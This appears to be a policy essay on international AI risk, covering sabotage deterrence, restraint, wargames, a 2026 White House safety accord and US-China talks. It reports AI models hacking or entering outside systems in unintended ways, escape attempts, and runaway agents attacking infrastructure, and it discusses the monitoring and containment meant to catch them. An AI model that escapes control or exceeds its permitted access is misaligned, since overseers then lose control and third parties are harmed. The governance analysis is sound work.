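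The threat of sabotage is credible only if carrying it out would be worthwhile. Suppose sabotage would cut the chance that a foreign project causes a disaster only from 30% to 20%, because its owners would rebuild it after a delay. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, sabotage has an expected benefit of 100. If sabotage also brings a 5% chance of a war that counts as a loss of 1,500, the expected loss from war is 75, so sabotage is narrowly worthwhile. At a 10% chance of war, that expected loss rises to 150 and sabotage is no longer worthwhile.

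#### Telling a reckless project from an advanced one

Now suppose the foreign project might be careful. A careful project has only a 6% chance of causing a disaster, and sabotage would cut this to 4%, for a benefit of 20. With the cost at 75, sabotage is worthwhile only if

(chance it is reckless × 100) + (chance it is careful × 20) > 75

which means that the attacker has to be at least 69% sure that the project is reckless.

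The evidence available to a government may not show whether a foreign AI project is reckless. Satellites can show how large a data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but a careful project and a reckless one can look identical from above. Reports of skipped tests can also mislead. Suppose 20% of advanced projects are reckless, and foreign spies receive such reports about 80% of the reckless projects and 30% of the careful ones. A project with a report against it then has only a 40% chance of being reckless. If spies received reports about just 5% of careful projects, the chance would be 80%. Analysts who fear missing a real danger will be tempted to treat the less reliable reports as if they were the more reliable ones, as happened with the missile gap.

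Good precautions can make a project look more threatening to rivals. OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection. A foreign state that did the same would be harder to spy on and sabotage, so its rivals might conclude that it was preparing a secret bid for dominance. Sabotage could also cause the accident it was meant to prevent if it damaged the monitoring or containment around a dangerous model.

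Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that the distinction doesn't matter, because a well-run project that gives one state control over the others is also intolerable. That answer is consistent, but it makes their proposal a response to capability rather than to unsafe practices. A state that expects to be attacked once its AI reaches a certain level, however careful it has been, can't reduce that risk by testing more. If the aim is to make foreign projects safer, the threat of attack has to be weaker for projects that admit inspectors.

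### How a leading state might reassure others

The other way to prevent such an attack is to give rivals less reason to fear the leader. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Unlike a pause, this strategy, which they call restraint, would allow the country to keep developing AI.

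Their main point is that reassurance doesn't have to be complete. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40% chance that it would then want to destroy its rivals. The combined chance is 12%. If the rival counts its own destruction as a loss of 1,000 and a preventive attack as a loss of 100, it will attack when the combined chance is above 10%. Lowering the last estimate from 40% to 30% brings the combined chance down to 9%, so the rival would not attack. If the rival were certain about the first two points, the last estimate would have to fall below 10%. Patell and Guest similarly find restraint hardest to demonstrate when everyone knows that the United States alone will get these capabilities.

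A government can make a promise believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it, for example by announcing the promise publicly. But if an aggressive government would lose 50 in reputation by breaking its promise and gain 500 from domination, it would make the promise now and break it later. Governments also change. If the present government would certainly keep its word, but each of the next three had an independent 20% chance of being willing to break it, the chance that at least one would be willing is 49%.

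Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack in this way. Some of their other proposals could start sooner, such as changing the rules on war powers and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave. The government's measures would have to cover private companies too, because foreign states may not distinguish the companies from the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as a sign of American state power.

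Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in 2025 that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They don't claim that restraint is the best option, and the writers they cite disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is.

Restraint could also make a foreign project safer. Patell and Guest note that states which feel threatened may develop AI more recklessly to keep up, so a rival that feels less threatened might spend more time on testing. But a promise about intentions does not protect against accidents. A leading state whose own models have escaped would also have to show other states how it contains them.

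### What players did in wargames

No government has yet had to deal with a serious loss of control abroad, so the nearest evidence comes from exercises.

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies, mainly American and Chinese. Over several rounds, they decide what to research, which policies to adopt and whether to cooperate, while facilitators work out the results and introduce crises. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators learned from 43 games over four years. Races tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and teams repeatedly stole competitors' work by exploiting weak computer security. An unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game.

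These are the impressions of facilitators, who didn't compare games in which teams received different evidence about a rival. The rules the designers wrote also affect how dangerous racing is and how much cooperation helps. The games can show which problems players overlook, but how often a disaster happens in them doesn't indicate how often it would happen in reality.

RAND has run exercises in which players act as senior US national security officials meeting during an AI crisis. In its loss-of-control scenario, cyberattacks damage American infrastructure before anyone knows whether a foreign state, criminals or an AI outside human control is responsible. The question of who or what was responsible shaped nearly all of the players' other decisions. They had familiar ways to respond to a hostile government but few prepared ways to stop an AI that no one was directing. The exercise suggests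 that officials who can't identify a runaway model may mistake it for an attack by the country it came from.

Everyone in this kind of exercise plays the American side, so it can't show how Chinese officials would react. The players also have only a few hours, know that nobody will die, and may not be the people who would hold office in a real crisis. Neither exercise tests the slower decision that governments face now, when a foreign project looks careless but nothing has gone badly wrong.

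### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks the monitoring
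3. an outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Mascellino noted that the companies are also supposed to prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents.

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and creates no new legal duties, though it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The outside auditor and the board committee are the most valuable parts of the accord because internal warnings are of limited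 use if the people who receive them can ignore them.

The accord is weak evidence of what its signatories intend, because a company that planned to change nothing could have signed it as easily as one that planned to comply. Outsiders will learn more from which auditor each company hires and what that auditor is allowed to publish. The accord doesn't require companies to make audit results public, so a rival or a foreign government may never see them.

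#### What such an accord could change

Gan applies the model of three racing laboratories to the accord. Each laboratory starts with half its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety, and the rest on serving customers. Gan treats the audits as a way to make every laboratory do more safety work, and compares this approach with a common rule on pace.

| Computing power spent on safety | Chance of catastrophe if laboratories race | Chance under a common rule on pace |
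|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 54% | 4% |

Multiplying safety work by five therefore cuts the risk by 21 percentage points, while a rule on pace cuts it by 69 points with no extra safety work. This is partly because laboratories go faster when safety improves. In the last row, racing laboratories raise their capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. Laboratories also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the risk from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but because laboratories speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

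The accord does not limit pace, so in this model each laboratory still gains as much by hurrying as it did before. Making the four layers mandatory would not change that.

The figures depend heavily on the assumed starting risk. If Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule cuts it to about 4%, a much smaller reduction. Racing laboratories that spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability research have nothing left for their customers, which is possible in the model because laboratories earn no customer income during the race. Real companies need that income, so they would probably speed up less, and the accord could work somewhat better than the table suggests.

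The model also can't measure the direct effects of monitoring, such as catching an escape attempt on the first day instead of the sixtieth. And it leaves out foreign laboratories, which the accord doesn't cover. A common rule that bound only American companies would look less attractive if the model included a Chinese competitor.

### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under Trump's administration. Asia Times reported that some Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans had asked for the talks because they feared losing their lead. An offer to discuss safety can therefore look like weakness,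 which may make the other side less willing to concede anything.

Xi visited Washington from 24 September. In remarks quoted by ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), he said the two countries should ensure AI is "always under human control". At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Neither announcement mentions limits, inspections or shared tests. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

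The incident channel is the more useful of the two agreements, because it addresses the problem RAND's players faced. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

The channel between the two governments is more useful if they share evidence through it, not just denials. Suppose AI agents running on Chinese servers attack American hospitals, and US officials think there is a 50% chance that China ordered it. A Chinese denial would hardly change that estimate, because China would deny it in either case. But suppose China would hand over the servers' records and help shut the agents down 60% of the time after an accident, and only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack. If China then cooperated in this way, the estimate would fall to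 14%. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what records to keep and share, since there would be no time to negotiate during the attack.

#### Trump's refusal

On 26 September, as Xi's visit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he also compared fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming, and said he would rather not "integrate" with China because America was leading by a lot. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. The Star reported on 2 October that he had again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

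If Trump doesn't believe AI is dangerous, no evidence of Chinese carelessness or escape attempts by American models will convince him that a limit is worthwhile. Someone would first have to persuade him of the danger with evidence he trusts. The American lead is a separate argument. It is a sound reason to withhold model weights and training methods, which China could use to catch up, but a much weaker reason to withhold safety methods. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons when it let the Soviet Union know about the locks on its weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

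Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks together. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports Trump's concern that regulation would hamper innovation.

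China has fairly consistently favoured international rules in public and presented itself as a partner for poorer countries. In July, it announced AI partnerships with 28 nations at a conference in Shanghai. But a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader, and it can call for human control of AI without changing anything at home. The American government could easily test China's sincerity by asking for something specific, such as a joint definition of a reportable incident or an exchange of tests for escape attempts. A refusal would be some evidence that China's calls for cooperation were mainly diplomacy, while an agreement would give both countries a better channel for dealing with incidents.

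Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes joint action very difficult. Public pressure could change this. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #83* the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Hendrycks had proposed deterrence by sabotage the year before, but the two approaches are compatible, since a state that fears sabotage has more reason to negotiate. However, only an agreement gives inspectors a way to find out which projects are reckless.
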